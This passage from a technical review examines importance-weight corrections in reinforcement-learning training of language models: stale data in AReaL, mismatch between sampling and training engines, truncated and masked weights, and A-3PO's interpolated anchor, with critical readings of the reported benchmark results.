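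According to the code guide, AReaL without the decoupled loss divides by the recorded sampling probabilities. The coupled runs therefore probably used PPO with the behaviour policy both for computing importance weights and for anchoring the update, which makes the weights correct but the anchor old. The table gives percentage accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Maximum staleness $\eta$ | AIME24, decoupled | AIME24, coupled | AIME25, decoupled | AIME25, coupled | AMC23, decoupled | AMC23, coupled | MATH 500, decoupled | MATH 500, coupled |
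|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | – | 32.9 | – | 84.4 | – | 89.2 | – |
| 1 | 42.1 | 41.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 85.2 | 83.3 | 89.8 | 89.9 |
| 2 | 41.8 | 40.0 | 32.5 | 32.1 | 84.3 | 82.3 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| 4 | 42.2 | 23.3 | 32.0 | 23.1 | 85.1 | 58.5 | 89.5 | 66.9 |
| 8 | 41.0 | 35.7 | 31.1 | 27.8 | 82.9 | 81.2 | 89.2 | 87.8 |
| 16 | 38.7 | 35.8 | 32.5 | 26.2 | 83.2 | 78.4 | 89.1 | 87.4 |
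| ∞ | 36.9 | 34.0 | 29.9 | 26.9 | 81.0 | 79.4 | 88.1 | 87.1 |

At a staleness of four, the coupled objective scored 23.3 on AIME24 and the decoupled one 42.2. This gap is the most striking in the comparison, but it is a poor guide to the usual benefit. Before any reinforcement learning, the model scored 29.3 on AIME24 and 84.3 on MATH 500, so the coupled run at $\eta=4$ made it worse on these and on the other two benchmarks. The coupled runs with older data all improved on the starting model. Their scores at 8 and 16 are about 12 points higher than at 4, which contradicts Fu and colleagues' claim that more staleness consistently degrades learning. The run at $\eta=4$ most likely collapsed for reasons that might not recur with another seed.

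Without that row, the decoupled objective's lead on AIME24 ranges from 0.3 points at $\eta=1$ to 5.3 points at $\eta=8$, and is 2.9 points at both $\eta=16$ and $\eta=\infty$.

Each score comes from a single training run. Fu and colleagues used one fixed random seed and give no error bars for the large experiments, because repeating them would have been expensive. Runs with the same seed can still differ, because small differences in timing determine which version of the model generates each token. Evaluation adds more noise. AIME24 has only 30 questions, and with 32 sampled answers to each, sampling error alone can reach 1.6 points for a single score.

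A smaller set of runs, on eight GPUs with shorter responses, gives an idea of the total noise. The AIME24 scores for $\eta$ = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 were 31.7, 32.6, 32.4, 34.1, 29.9 and 32.8. They vary by about four points with no trend, and synchronous training ($\eta = 0$) came second to last. Differences of one or two points in the main table, including all of those at $\eta$ = 1 and 2, therefore mean little. The gap at $\eta = 8$ is more convincing. The decoupled objective also did better on AIME24 in all six pairs of runs, which would happen by chance once in 64 times if it made no difference.

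Some of the settings are also uncertain. The release post gives a limit of 8,192 generated tokens for the ablation, whereas the paper's list of training settings gives 27,648. Longer responses span more versions, so the limit affects how much staleness a given $\eta$ produces. The paper's default for mathematics is $\eta=8$, but the scores of its main 1.5B run match those for $\eta=4$ on all four benchmarks, so the 14.8 hours may be for $\eta=4$. According to the post, the effect of staleness can also depend on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of minibatches, among other things.

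With no limit on staleness, the model trained with the decoupled objective scored 36.9 on AIME24, about five points below synchronous training. As on Procgen, decoupling was enough only when staleness was limited, so AReaL also needs the staleness bound.

The throughput figures suggest that the staleness bound can often be tight. In the eight-GPU runs, allowing one version of staleness raised throughput by 76%, from 27,100 to 47,800. Going from one version to 16 added only another 9%. At $\eta=1$, the coupled objective was also nearly as good as the decoupled one in the main ablation, so a small system with short responses might not need a separate anchor. Fu and colleagues recommend a larger $\eta$ because a few extremely long responses can delay generation under a tight bound. The typical range in AReaL's current documentation, *Asynchronous RL*, is 2 to 8.

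The ablation also does not show why the decoupled objective did better. Moving the anchor has two effects. It removes the old clipping range, which blocks useful updates on tokens whose probabilities have already changed, and it adds a new range around the recent policy. The new range can clip tokens in only three of the four minibatches, and only when updates on other responses have changed those tokens' probabilities enough, so removing the old range may account for most of the gain. A run with the same importance weights and no clipping would show how much the new anchor adds.

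## Sampler and trainer disagree: the behaviour weight as a general correction, 2025

AReaL needed a behaviour weight because older versions of the model had generated its data. In the second half of 2025, two other groups found that training can need the same weight even when the current version generates the data. Most systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. Even with the same model parameters and the same text, the two programs assign different probabilities to the next token, so the sampling program is in effect a separate behaviour policy.

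### One set of weights, two sets of probabilities

The sampling program is an inference engine, such as vLLM, built to generate text quickly. The training engine, such as FSDP, also has to compute gradients. *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on a model with 32 billion parameters and reports that vLLM gave some tokens a probability of 1 when FSDP gave them a probability of 0. Later slides, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), report a smaller maximum gap, about 0.4, for a model with 0.5 billion parameters on school mathematics.

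The differences begin with rounding. In arithmetic that keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. GPUs split long sums into parts. The two engines split them differently and often store numbers at different precision. Yao and colleagues found a larger maximum gap when the engines differed more in how they divided the model across GPUs. They also found a larger maximum gap in longer responses, though a longer response has more tokens and so more chances for an extreme gap.

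A further problem arises in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, which changes everything the later layers compute. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the raw outputs of the two engines. In an ordinary model, the differences were no larger than rounding would explain. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were small, but a few were very large, and these large differences grew when the engines picked different experts at more layers.

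Yao and colleagues narrowed the gap, but did not close it, by changing vLLM to compute its last layer at higher precision and to return the probabilities it actually samples from. Any later correction also depends on reporting these probabilities correctly. If the sampler chooses only among the most likely tokens but reports each token's probability among all tokens, the behaviour weight has the wrong denominator. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this error alongside retokenisation, where the trainer splits the text into different tokens from the ones the sampler chose. Fixing both in software leaves the algorithm to correct only for the age of the weights and differences in the engines' arithmetic.

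Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, encountered the problem when their training runs failed. They were training Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems with tools, using GRPO, a variant of PPO that computes advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt. The trainer took one gradient step on each batch of 1,024 responses in some runs and four in others. All four runs learned steadily at first, but then their gradients suddenly exploded and the models collapsed.

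Staleness can't explain the failures in runs with one step per batch, because the same weights generated each batch and were then updated on it. The usual remedies didn't help, which led Liu and colleagues to suspect the gap between the sampling and training engines. Four failed runs don't prove that this gap was the cause, and Liu and colleagues have since revised their post to limit its claims to the runs that support them.

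It is also unclear whether the gap grows during training. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch* treats the part due to the engines' arithmetic as roughly fixed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Precision*, found that the gap and the noise in the gradient increased together, and they propose a schedule that lowers the learning rate. If they are right, the gap depends partly on how training has changed the model, and a correction that works early in a run may not be enough later.

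### Truncated importance sampling

At the time, verl and OpenRLHF, another training library, recomputed the old policy's probabilities in the training engine. The ratio then started at 1, as in standard PPO, but the objective did not include the probabilities the sampler had used. This objective uses the recent policy both as the behaviour policy and as the anchor for the update, and it was highly unstable on Procgen with slightly stale data. Here, the weights would be wrong even with perfectly fresh data, because the sampler and trainer computed different probabilities.

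Yao and colleagues kept the recomputed probabilities and added a weight with an upper limit $C$. With $\pi^{\text{train}}$ and $\pi^{\text{infer}}$ for the probabilities from the two engines, each token contributes

$$\min\!\Big(\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi^{\text{infer}}_{\text{old}}},\,C\Big)\cdot\min\big(r_tA,\;\mathrm{clip}(r_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A\big),\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_\theta}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}.$$

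They call this truncated importance sampling (TIS). Apart from the limit, it is the decoupled objective of 2021, with the sampler's probabilities as the behaviour policy and the trainer's recomputed probabilities as the anchor. Hilton and colleagues separated two policies of different ages, whereas here both have the same weights and differ only in the software that runs them.

In an asynchronous system, one weight covers both gaps, because it is a product:

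$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}=\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{recent}}}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}\cdot\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi^{\text{infer}}_{\text{old}}}.$$

Suppose the sampler recorded a probability of 0.10 for a token. The training engine would have given 0.11 with the same old weights, and it gives 0.20 with the recent ones. The factor for the change in weights is 0.20/0.11, or about 1.82, and the factor for the difference between engines is 0.11/0.10, or 1.1. Their product is 2, which the trainer can compute directly as 0.20/0.10, without the 0.11. A system like AReaL, which stores the sampler's own probabilities, therefore corrects for the difference between engines without extra work.

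Yao and colleagues compared TIS with three alternatives on school mathematics, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Only TIS worked consistently. Recomputing without a weight could make the model's outputs lose almost all their variety. Using the exact weight, with no upper limit, amplified noise in the gradient. The third alternative put the sampler's probability in the denominator of PPO's clipped ratio, so the ratio could fall outside the clipping range before training on the batch began.

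The benefit of TIS depended on the size of the gap. TIS improved training of the 32-billion-parameter model on hard problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the gap was small, TIS didn't always help but did no harm. The gap also seemed to matter little when a 32-billion-parameter model trained on easy problems.

The correction also let Yao and colleagues accept a larger gap between sampler and trainer in exchange for speed. Generation took about 70% of the training time in the 32-billion-parameter runs, so they sped it up by storing the sampler's numbers in 8 bits. This made the sampler's probabilities less accurate and, without a correction, the trained model worse. With TIS, training with the 8-bit sampler worked as well as training with the 16-bit sampler and TIS, and better than training with the 16-bit sampler alone.

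### verl's two modes

verl now offers the choice between these objectives as a setting. In decoupled mode, the trainer recomputes the anchor for each batch with an extra forward pass, as AReaL does. In bypass mode, the trainer skips that pass and uses the sampler's recorded probabilities as the anchor too. Li regards both as mathematically correct and recommends bypass mode where speed matters or the gap is negligible.

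The difference appears at the first gradient step. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the training engine gives it 0.13, so the correct importance weight is 1.3. The table shows the factor that multiplies $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ for a good token (advantage +1) and a bad one (advantage −1), with a clipping range of 0.2.

| Objective | Denominator of the clipped ratio | Separate weight | Good token | Bad token |
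|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed anchor without a weight | 0.13 | none | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Bypass mode | 0.10 | none | 0 | −1.3 |
| Bypass mode with an added weight | 0.10 | 1.3 | 0 | −1.69 |
| Decoupled mode | 0.13 | 1.3 | 1.3 | −1.3 |

In bypass mode, the ratio starts at 1.3 because the sampler and trainer compute different probabilities for the same token. This is outside the clipping range, so the good token has no gradient even though the policy hasn't moved. The bad token gets the correct factor, because the ratio is itself the importance weight. Adding a separate weight would apply the correction twice and give 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69.

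Bypass mode can also drop clipping and use a plain policy gradient with an explicit weight, $w=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{behav}}$. The weight now contains the current policy, so the trainer has to block the gradient through it. Without that block, differentiating $w\log\pi_\theta$ gives

$$w\,(1+\log\pi_\theta)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta,$$

where the correct result is $w\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Li describes the extra term as a bias, but it can be worse than that. For a token with a probability of 0.20, the factor in brackets is about −0.61, so the update would make good tokens less likely. The sign is wrong for every token with a probability below about 0.37. Decoupled mode avoids this trap because the policies in its weight stay fixed throughout the update.

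### The variance of a token's weight

An exact weight gives the right gradient on average, but a few tokens can dominate a batch. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a change of expert that produces a ratio of about 900. A weight that large arises when the sampler chose a token at a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.9. The paper reverses these probabilities, with 0.9 from the sampler and 0.001 from the trainer, which would give a harmless weight of about 0.001.

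In bypass mode, such a token enters the clipped ratio. If its advantage is negative, clipping doesn't apply, and its gradient is 900 times the normal size. In decoupled mode, the factor of 900 goes into the behaviour weight, which is capped at 2. The cap thus restores some of the protection lost by splitting PPO's old policy in two.

Yu and colleagues found that, in a mixture-of-experts model after training, tokens with weights above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the weights' variance. Their bound on the variance of the gradient was more than twenty times higher with exact weights than without weights.

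Two common ways to handle a large weight are truncation, which lowers it to a cap, and masking, which drops the token by setting its weight to zero. With a cap of 2, a token whose correct weight is 50 gets a weight of 2 under truncation and 0 under masking. Both introduce bias because neither uses the correct weight. Li recommends truncation when the large weights carry real information and masking when they are likely to come from garbage. IcePop masks tokens whose weights are too high or too low.

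A fixed cap also treats equal disagreements between the engines unequally. Let $p$ be the trainer's probability for the token and $d$ the difference between the log-odds from the two engines. Yu and colleagues show that the weight is

$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{d}.$$

If $e^d=3$, a token with $p=0.10$ has a weight $k$ of 2.8, while a token with $p=0.99$ has a weight of 1.02. A cap of 2 on $k$ lowers only the weight of the unlikely token, although the engines differ by the same $d$ on both. In their measurements, the spread of $d$ hardly depended on how confident the model was. They therefore cap $e^d$ instead of $k$, a method they call calibrated importance sampling (CIS). The limit on the weight then becomes $1+\lambda(1-p)$. With their setting of $\lambda=2.3$, the limit is 3.07 at $p=0.10$ and 1.023 at $p=0.99$.

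### The text before the token

All these weights correct each token's probability given the text before it, but not how often the sampler produces that text. Suppose, with exaggerated numbers, that the sampler begins 80% of its responses with a certain step, the trainer's policy would begin only 50% with it, and the two engines assign equal probabilities to everything that follows. The opening step gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Every later token has a ratio of 1 and keeps full weight, but it should also have a weight of 0.625, because the text it continues appears too often in the batch.

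The error can build up with length. If the two next-token distributions never differ by more than $\Delta$ in total variation, the distributions over the first $t-1$ tokens differ by at most $(t-1)\Delta$, as Li and colleagues prove by induction. Adding this over all $T$ positions gives

$$\Delta\,(0+1+\dots+(T-1))=\frac{T(T-1)}{2}\,\Delta,$$

so the possible bias grows as $T^2\Delta$. A response ten times as long allows about a hundred times the bias. Li and Liu (2025), in a follow-up to *When Speed Kills Stability*, consider this tolerable when the gap comes only from updates to the policy, because clipping can limit those. They consider it intolerable when the gap comes from the engines or the choice of experts, which clipping doesn't control.

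This is a worst case, and for language models it gives little information about actual errors. With 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, the classical bound on the error of the surrogate objective is 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds, the best of which gives 4.1 for a similar example. They call it non-vacuous, but it still exceeds the maximum reward.

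Sequence-level weights remove the bias by multiplying the ratios of all the tokens in a response and applying the product to each token. This is ordinary importance sampling with the whole response as the sample, so it gives exactly the average under the policy being trained.

The correction increases variance. Let $1+\chi^2$ be the average squared weight of a token. Li and Liu show that the variance of a sequence-level estimate can grow as $(1+\chi^2)^T$ over $T$ tokens. With $\chi^2=0.001$, this is about 1.1 for 100 tokens, 2.7 for 1,000 and 22,000 for 10,000. *Training Inference Mismatch*, part of the documentation for Swift, another training library, uses the effective sample size, which is the share of a batch that still contributes after weighting. When the weights average 1, this share is one divided by their average square. If that average square reached 22,000, a batch of 8,192 responses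 would have an effective size of less than one response.

Trainers therefore truncate or mask sequence-level weights too, which creates a bias against long responses. In Li's example, the ratio is 1.1 at every token. A 10-token response has a weight of about 2.6, below a typical threshold of 5, but a 100-token response has a weight of about 13,780, so a mask removes it even though its tokens are no further from the sampler's policy. Reasoning models would then learn mostly from their short responses.

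The example is unusual because, in text from the sampler, the ratio at each position averages 1, not more. Its logarithm averages minus the KL divergence, so with a divergence of 0.01 per token, a typical response of 100 tokens has a weight of about 0.37, and a typical response of 1,000 tokens has a weight of about 0.00005. Length does cause a problem, but most long responses lose their influence because their weights are tiny, while a few have enormous weights.

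A length-independent alternative is the geometric mean of the ratios, $\big(\prod_t k_t\big)^{1/T}$, which is 1.1 for both of Li's responses. verl uses it only to decide which responses to reject, typically those whose mean falls outside 0.999 to 1.001. According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted a version of this filter.

However, averaging can hide a single bad token. If one token in 10,000 has a ratio of 900 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the geometric mean is only 1.0007. High and low ratios can also cancel out. verl therefore offers a filter based on the average of $k_t-\log k_t-1$, which is never negative. For the same response, this average is 0.089, well above the usual limits of 0.001 to 0.01. Neither filter corrects the weights of the responses it keeps, so Li suggests combining them with truncated token-level weights.

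Li and colleagues' own method, Trust Region Masking, goes further and drops a whole response if the KL divergence at any one token exceeds a limit. They argue that masking only that token leaves the two policies as far apart as before. Their guarantee of improvement holds only if every text the model could generate stays within the limit, and they acknowledge that there would then be nothing to mask. In practice the mask reduces noise, and the share of responses it accepts shows whether that condition is plausible.

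This method also removes long responses more often than short ones. If one token in 10,000 breaks the limit, the mask removes about 1% of responses with 100 tokens and a third of those with 4,096. Li and colleagues propose variants that adjust for length.

### How the corrections compare in training

Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and changed only how the trainer handled the mismatch. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

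| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.99 ± 0.22 | 35.83 ± 1.08 | 68.26 ± 0.27 |
| Exact token weights | 32.48 ± 1.21 | 35.47 ± 0.34 | 68.72 ± 0.30 |
| Token weights, truncated (TIS) | 31.40 ± 2.47 | 36.02 ± 0.51 | 69.14 ± 0.30 |
| Token weights, masked (IcePop) | 34.18 ± 0.55 | 36.73 ± 0.73 | 68.99 ± 0.51 |
| Sequence weights, truncated | 32.28 ± 0.86 | 35.95 ± 0.20 | 68.99 ± 0.61 |
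| Sequence weights, masked | 31.15 ± 0.67 | 36.10 ± 0.71 | 68.68 ± 0.15 |
| CIS | 34.78 ± 0.25 | 37.16 ± 0.73 | 69.88 ± 0.55 |

Neither truncation nor masking was consistently better at the token or sequence level, and many of the differences were no larger than the variation between seeds. Sequence-level weights did no better than token-level ones, despite having less bias in theory, but answers to school mathematics problems are short, so this is a weak test of an argument about long responses. CIS performed best on all three models, but its lead over the next-best method was small, and its threshold was the best of those Yu and colleagues tried on the Qwen1.5 model.

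Poorly chosen thresholds reduced accuracy far more than the choice between methods did. On the Qwen1.5 model, lowering the TIS cap from 2 to 1.13 cut average accuracy from 31.40 to 8.88. That cap changed about as many tokens as CIS did (4.3% against 3.8%), but mostly tokens where the model's predictions were uncertain. Adding a lower limit of about 0.5 to the CIS weights reduced its accuracy to 6.01. Small weights belong to tokens that the sampler produces too often, so raising those weights brings back the sampler's error.

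The best evidence for handling whole responses comes from a harder task, in which Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on competition mathematics with vLLM and FSDP. Ordinary PPO clipping was less stable than token-level weights without clipping, and the gap between the engines grew. Trust Region Masking kept training stable with a limit of 0.05 on the largest divergence in a response, or 0.001 on the average divergence. Limits about twice as loose failed when used separately but worked when combined. These limits are much looser than the 0.0001 in the theoretical example, so the theory doesn't account for the stability.

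*Beyond Precision* (2026), the later paper version of the work on learning rates, objects to masking and clipping altogether, arguing that they are heuristics with a fundamental flaw and can even cause long runs to collapse. The runs on school mathematics are not enough to tell whether this is true.

### The claim of batch-size invariance

Li lists batch-size invariance as an advantage of decoupled mode over bypass mode. But that property requires the anchor's age, measured in experience, to stay constant, and an anchor recomputed for every batch can't meet this condition.

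Liu and colleagues used 1,024 responses per batch and 256 per minibatch, so the trainer takes four gradient steps before it recomputes the anchor. Clipping at 0.2 lets the probability of a token with positive advantage rise by 20% over those 1,024 responses before its gradient disappears. If both sizes are divided by four, the trainer still takes four steps per anchor, but it uses four anchors over 1,024 responses. The limit over those responses becomes $1.2^4$, or about 2.07, so the probability can double. Under the 2021 rule, the anchor's age in gradient steps should have quadrupled, but it hasn't changed. If only the batch shrinks, to 256 responses, the trainer takes one step per anchor and clipping never acts.

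In a synchronous run, bypass mode has the same problem, because its anchor comes from the same weights as the recomputed anchor and is therefore equally old.

The claim seems to rest on a different account of the problem. Li attributes PPO's sensitivity to changes in the behaviour policy caused by combining data from several workers or from a replay buffer. But the sensitivity that Hilton and colleagues removed appears even when a single policy generates all the data.

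A trainer could meet the condition by keeping one anchor for four of the smaller batches. It would then need the anchor's probabilities for responses that didn't exist when it saved the anchor, so it would have to keep a second copy of the weights. Recomputing the anchor was meant to avoid that copy.

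## Replacing the anchor's forward pass, 2025 to 2026

In *A-3PO*, Li, Wu and Shen (2025) found that computing the anchor's probabilities with an extra forward pass took about 4 to 8 seconds per training step for models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their method instead estimates those probabilities from numbers the trainer already has, which takes about a thousandth of a second.

Training on a batch once takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so the anchor's forward pass is about a quarter of the trainer's computation. Dropping it can make the trainer at most about 1.33 times as fast, and the whole system gains less if the trainer also spends time waiting for responses.

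### Interpolating the anchor

A-3PO keeps the decoupled objective but places the anchor between the behaviour policy and the current policy, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log\pi_{\text{prox}}=\alpha\log\pi_{\text{behav}}+(1-\alpha)\log\pi_\theta,\qquad \alpha=\frac1d\ \text{ for } d\ge1.$$

Here $d$ is the token's staleness in versions.

The formula in AReaL's documentation for the released feature, *Proximal Log-Probability Approximation* (2025), explains the choice of $1/d$. It assumes that the anchor is one version behind the current policy and that a token's log-probability has changed by the same amount with each version since the token was sampled. If the token is four versions old, the anchor's log-probability should be three quarters of the way from the old value to the current one, so the old value gets a weight of 1/4.

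In the earlier example, the old model sampled the token with probability 0.10 and the current policy gives it 0.20. At a staleness of four, the interpolated anchor is $0.10^{1/4}\times0.20^{3/4}\approx0.168$. A recomputed anchor would stay at 0.20 throughout the update, but the interpolated anchor changes with $\pi_\theta$. If the token's probability doubled during the update, the interpolated anchor would rise by a factor of 1.68, so it can't restrain the policy much.

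### The equivalent clipping range

Write $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{behav}}$ for the true importance ratio. Substituting the interpolated anchor into the two factors of the decoupled objective gives

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}=\rho^{1/d},\qquad \frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}=\rho^{1-1/d}.$$

Clipping removes a good token's gradient when $\rho^{1/d}$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$, which happens exactly when $\rho$ exceeds $(1+\epsilon)^d$. Inside the range the anchor cancels, as in any decoupled objective. If the trainer holds the anchor constant when it differentiates, the gradient from one token is therefore

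$$g=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A>0 \text{ and } \rho>(1+\epsilon)^d,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } A<0 \text{ and } \rho<(1-\epsilon)^d,\\[2pt] \rho\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is PPO in which the behaviour policy also anchors the update and the clipping range widens as the data ages. Guan and colleagues derive the same result for any $\alpha$, with $1/\alpha$ as the exponent. When they trained without the interpolation and set the equivalent clipping limits directly, the training curve was almost indistinguishable from that of the run with interpolation.

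The table applies this to the example token with $\epsilon=0.2$.

| Staleness $d$ | Interpolated anchor | Proximal ratio | Behaviour weight | Range for $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{behav}}$ | Limits on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.080 to 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.141 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.64 to 1.44 | 0.064 to 0.144 |
| 4 | 0.168 | 1.19 | 1.68 | 0.41 to 2.07 | 0.041 to 0.207 |
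| 8 | 0.183 | 1.09 | 1.83 | 0.17 to 4.30 | 0.017 to 0.430 |

With a recomputed anchor, the limits would be 0.16 and 0.24 in every row. At a staleness of one, A-3PO is coupled PPO, the same objective as verl's bypass mode, and older tokens get more room. (SAT, another method for asynchronous training, does the opposite.)

The wider range can be read as a limit on the token's average rate of change. The quantity $\rho^{1/d}$ is the average factor by which the token's probability has changed per version, so A-3PO clips tokens that have moved by more than 20% per version on average. This resembles the limit that Hilton and colleagues think PPO imposes on how fast the policy changes. But the average covers the token's whole history, while a recomputed anchor limits only the current update. Under A-3PO, a token whose probability has not changed for four versions can double in the current update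 before clipping acts, while the example token, which has already doubled, can rise very little before it is clipped.

The published versions of *A-3PO* treat fresh data differently. A March 2026 revision sets $\alpha=0$ when $d=0$, so the anchor equals the current policy and clipping never takes effect. Standard PPO can clip from the second gradient step on a batch, and the A-3PO trainer took four steps per batch, so this rule does not recover standard PPO, although Li and colleagues say it does. The *Reinforcement Learning Journal* version (Li, Wu and Shen, 2026) sets $\alpha=1$ instead, which does give standard PPO. Both versions report the same times and scores, so it is unclear which rule the experiments used.

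It is also unclear whether the trainer holds the anchor constant. The code listing in both versions computes the anchor from $\pi_\theta$ without blocking the gradient, although the program may block it elsewhere. If the gradient flowed through the anchor in both factors, tokens inside the range would be unaffected, but outside the range the behaviour weight would still grow with $\pi_\theta$. At a staleness of four, crossing the limit would then reduce a good token's gradient by only a quarter, when it should reduce the gradient to zero.

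AReaL offers a second variant that averages probabilities instead of log-probabilities. At staleness $d$, the anchor is then at least $(1-1/d)\,\pi_\theta$, so the proximal ratio can't exceed $d/(d-1)$. When $d$ is six or more, this limit is at most 1.2, so clipping with $\epsilon=0.2$ never affects tokens with positive advantage.

### Does interpolation make training more stable?

Li and colleagues claim that the interpolated anchor keeps updates stable as well as saving time. They prove that it always lies between the behaviour policy and the current policy, and that as staleness grows, the proximal ratio tends to 1 and its variance vanishes. They argue that these properties prevent extreme ratios.

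The first property is true, but it doesn't show that an anchor works well, because both endpoints have it too. Using the behavior policy as the anchor gives coupled PPO, which did worse on stale data in the AReaL ablation, and using the current policy means that nothing is ever clipped.

The second property doesn't limit the size of the gradient. The proximal ratio and the behaviour weight always multiply to $\rho$, so shrinking one enlarges the other. Suppose a bad token has become 16 times more likely over four versions. Its proximal ratio is 2 and its behaviour weight is 8, so its gradient is still 16 times the normal size. The proof also keeps $\rho$ fixed as $d$ goes to infinity, but in training $\rho$ usually moves away from 1 as the data gets older. If a token's probability rises by 10% with every version, its proximal ratio stays at 1.1 however old the data is.

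Interpolation can weaken an existing safeguard, such as the threshold of 5 on the behaviour weight in asyncwebrl, whose training code comes from AReaL. With a recomputed anchor, that threshold removes a token at the start of the update if $\rho$ is above 5. Interpolating the anchor raises this limit on $\rho$ to $5^{d/(d-1)}$, which is about 8.5 at a staleness $d$ of four and 25 at a staleness of two. At a staleness of one, every behaviour weight is 1, so the threshold never removes a token.

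The training logs in the paper are weaker evidence than they look. Li and colleagues point out that interpolation gives smaller extreme importance weights and fewer clipped tokens than a recomputed anchor. But under interpolation each factor is $\rho$ raised to a power of at most 1, so a plot of either factor will look less extreme than a plot of $\rho$, which is what multiplies the gradient. A wider clipping range also tends to clip fewer tokens. Li and colleagues take very high weights in the larger recomputed run as a sign of instability, yet that run finished with about the same score as the interpolated one, and the policy's entropy fell in a similar way under both methods.

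### Training times and scores

Li and colleagues ran two comparisons in AReaL, both with GRPO advantages and four gradient steps per batch. In the smaller one, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, with 256 prompts per batch and four responses to each. In the larger one, they trained Qwen3-8B on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of harder mathematics problems, with 128 prompts per batch. They trained with each method for the same number of epochs and scored it by the final reward on held-out problems.

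| Method | 1.5B, hours | 1.5B, score | 8B, hours | 8B, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous GRPO | 2.36 | 0.793 | 26.15 | 0.443 |
| Asynchronous, recomputed anchor | 1.82 | 0.797 | 16.10 | 0.627 |
| Asynchronous, interpolated anchor | 1.53 | 0.791 | 14.54 | 0.623 |

The advertised 1.8-fold speedup compares A-3PO, which took 14.54 hours, with synchronous training, which took 26.15. Asynchronous training with a recomputed anchor is already 1.6 times as fast as synchronous training. Interpolation alone speeds up training by a factor of 1.2 for the small model and 1.1 for the large one.

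AReaL's own test showed a slightly larger speedup. With the same 1.5B model and dataset and a staleness of eight, 300 training steps took 207 minutes with recomputation and 163 with interpolation, a factor of 1.27. The final evaluation scores were 0.795 with recomputation, 0.799 with logarithmic interpolation and 0.796 with linear interpolation. For tokens eight versions old, the linear version has no upper clipping limit at $\epsilon=0.2$, so these scores suggest that the limit had little effect on this task. They don't show that interpolation would work well in place of an anchor on tasks where the anchor matters.

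On outside benchmarks, the two asynchronously trained 8B models each solved 20 of the 30 AIME24 problems. The interpolated one scored 66.6% on MATH500 and the recomputed one 62.8%. This gap of 19 problems out of 500 could easily be chance, since each score has a standard error of about two points.

The score of 0.443 for synchronous training is hard to explain. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the benefits of the decoupled loss at larger scale. But a synchronous run has no stale data to correct for, and on fresh data the two objectives are the same apart from differences between the engines. Decoupling should help an asynchronous run catch up with a synchronous one, but there is no obvious reason for it to finish 0.18 ahead. In the AReaL experiments, synchronous and asynchronous training reached similar scores for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

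The mismatch between sampling and training engines is one possible explanation, but the synchronous run skipped the recomputation, so it probably divided by the sampler's recorded probabilities, which would already correct the weights for that mismatch. The run also did not collapse in any obvious way, since its entropy declined much as it did in the other two runs.

The benchmark scores suggest a different cause. A model that solves two thirds of AIME24 should score much higher on MATH500, but neither asynchronous model did. The 1.5B model in the AReaL ablation scored 42 on AIME24 and 89 on MATH500. Something other than mathematical ability, such as answer format or truncated responses, may have affected the asynchronous models' scores. Training capped responses at 2,048 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, so a run could gain a lot by learning to finish within the limit. Li and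 colleagues report no repeated runs, and all three methods shared one learning rate. Training synchronously with the decoupled loss would show whether the loss caused the difference. Until then, the comparison with the recomputed anchor is the more reliable one.

### When developers recommend interpolation

AReaL still recomputes the anchor by default. Its developers recommend interpolation when staleness is between one and five updates and the forward pass is expensive. They urge caution above ten updates, when the policy changes erratically, and early in training, because the method assumes smooth changes. The equivalent clipping range supports the warning about high staleness, since it runs from about 0.11 to 6.2 at a staleness of ten and $\epsilon=0.2$.

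A diagnostic mode computes both anchors and reports the difference. The documentation lists errors of 0.001 to 0.01 in log-probability as typical good values, which are much smaller than a clipping range of 20%. But the errors are small when the policy has barely changed since sampling, and an anchor has little effect then. Interpolation is least accurate when the policy is changing fast, which is when limiting the update would be most useful.

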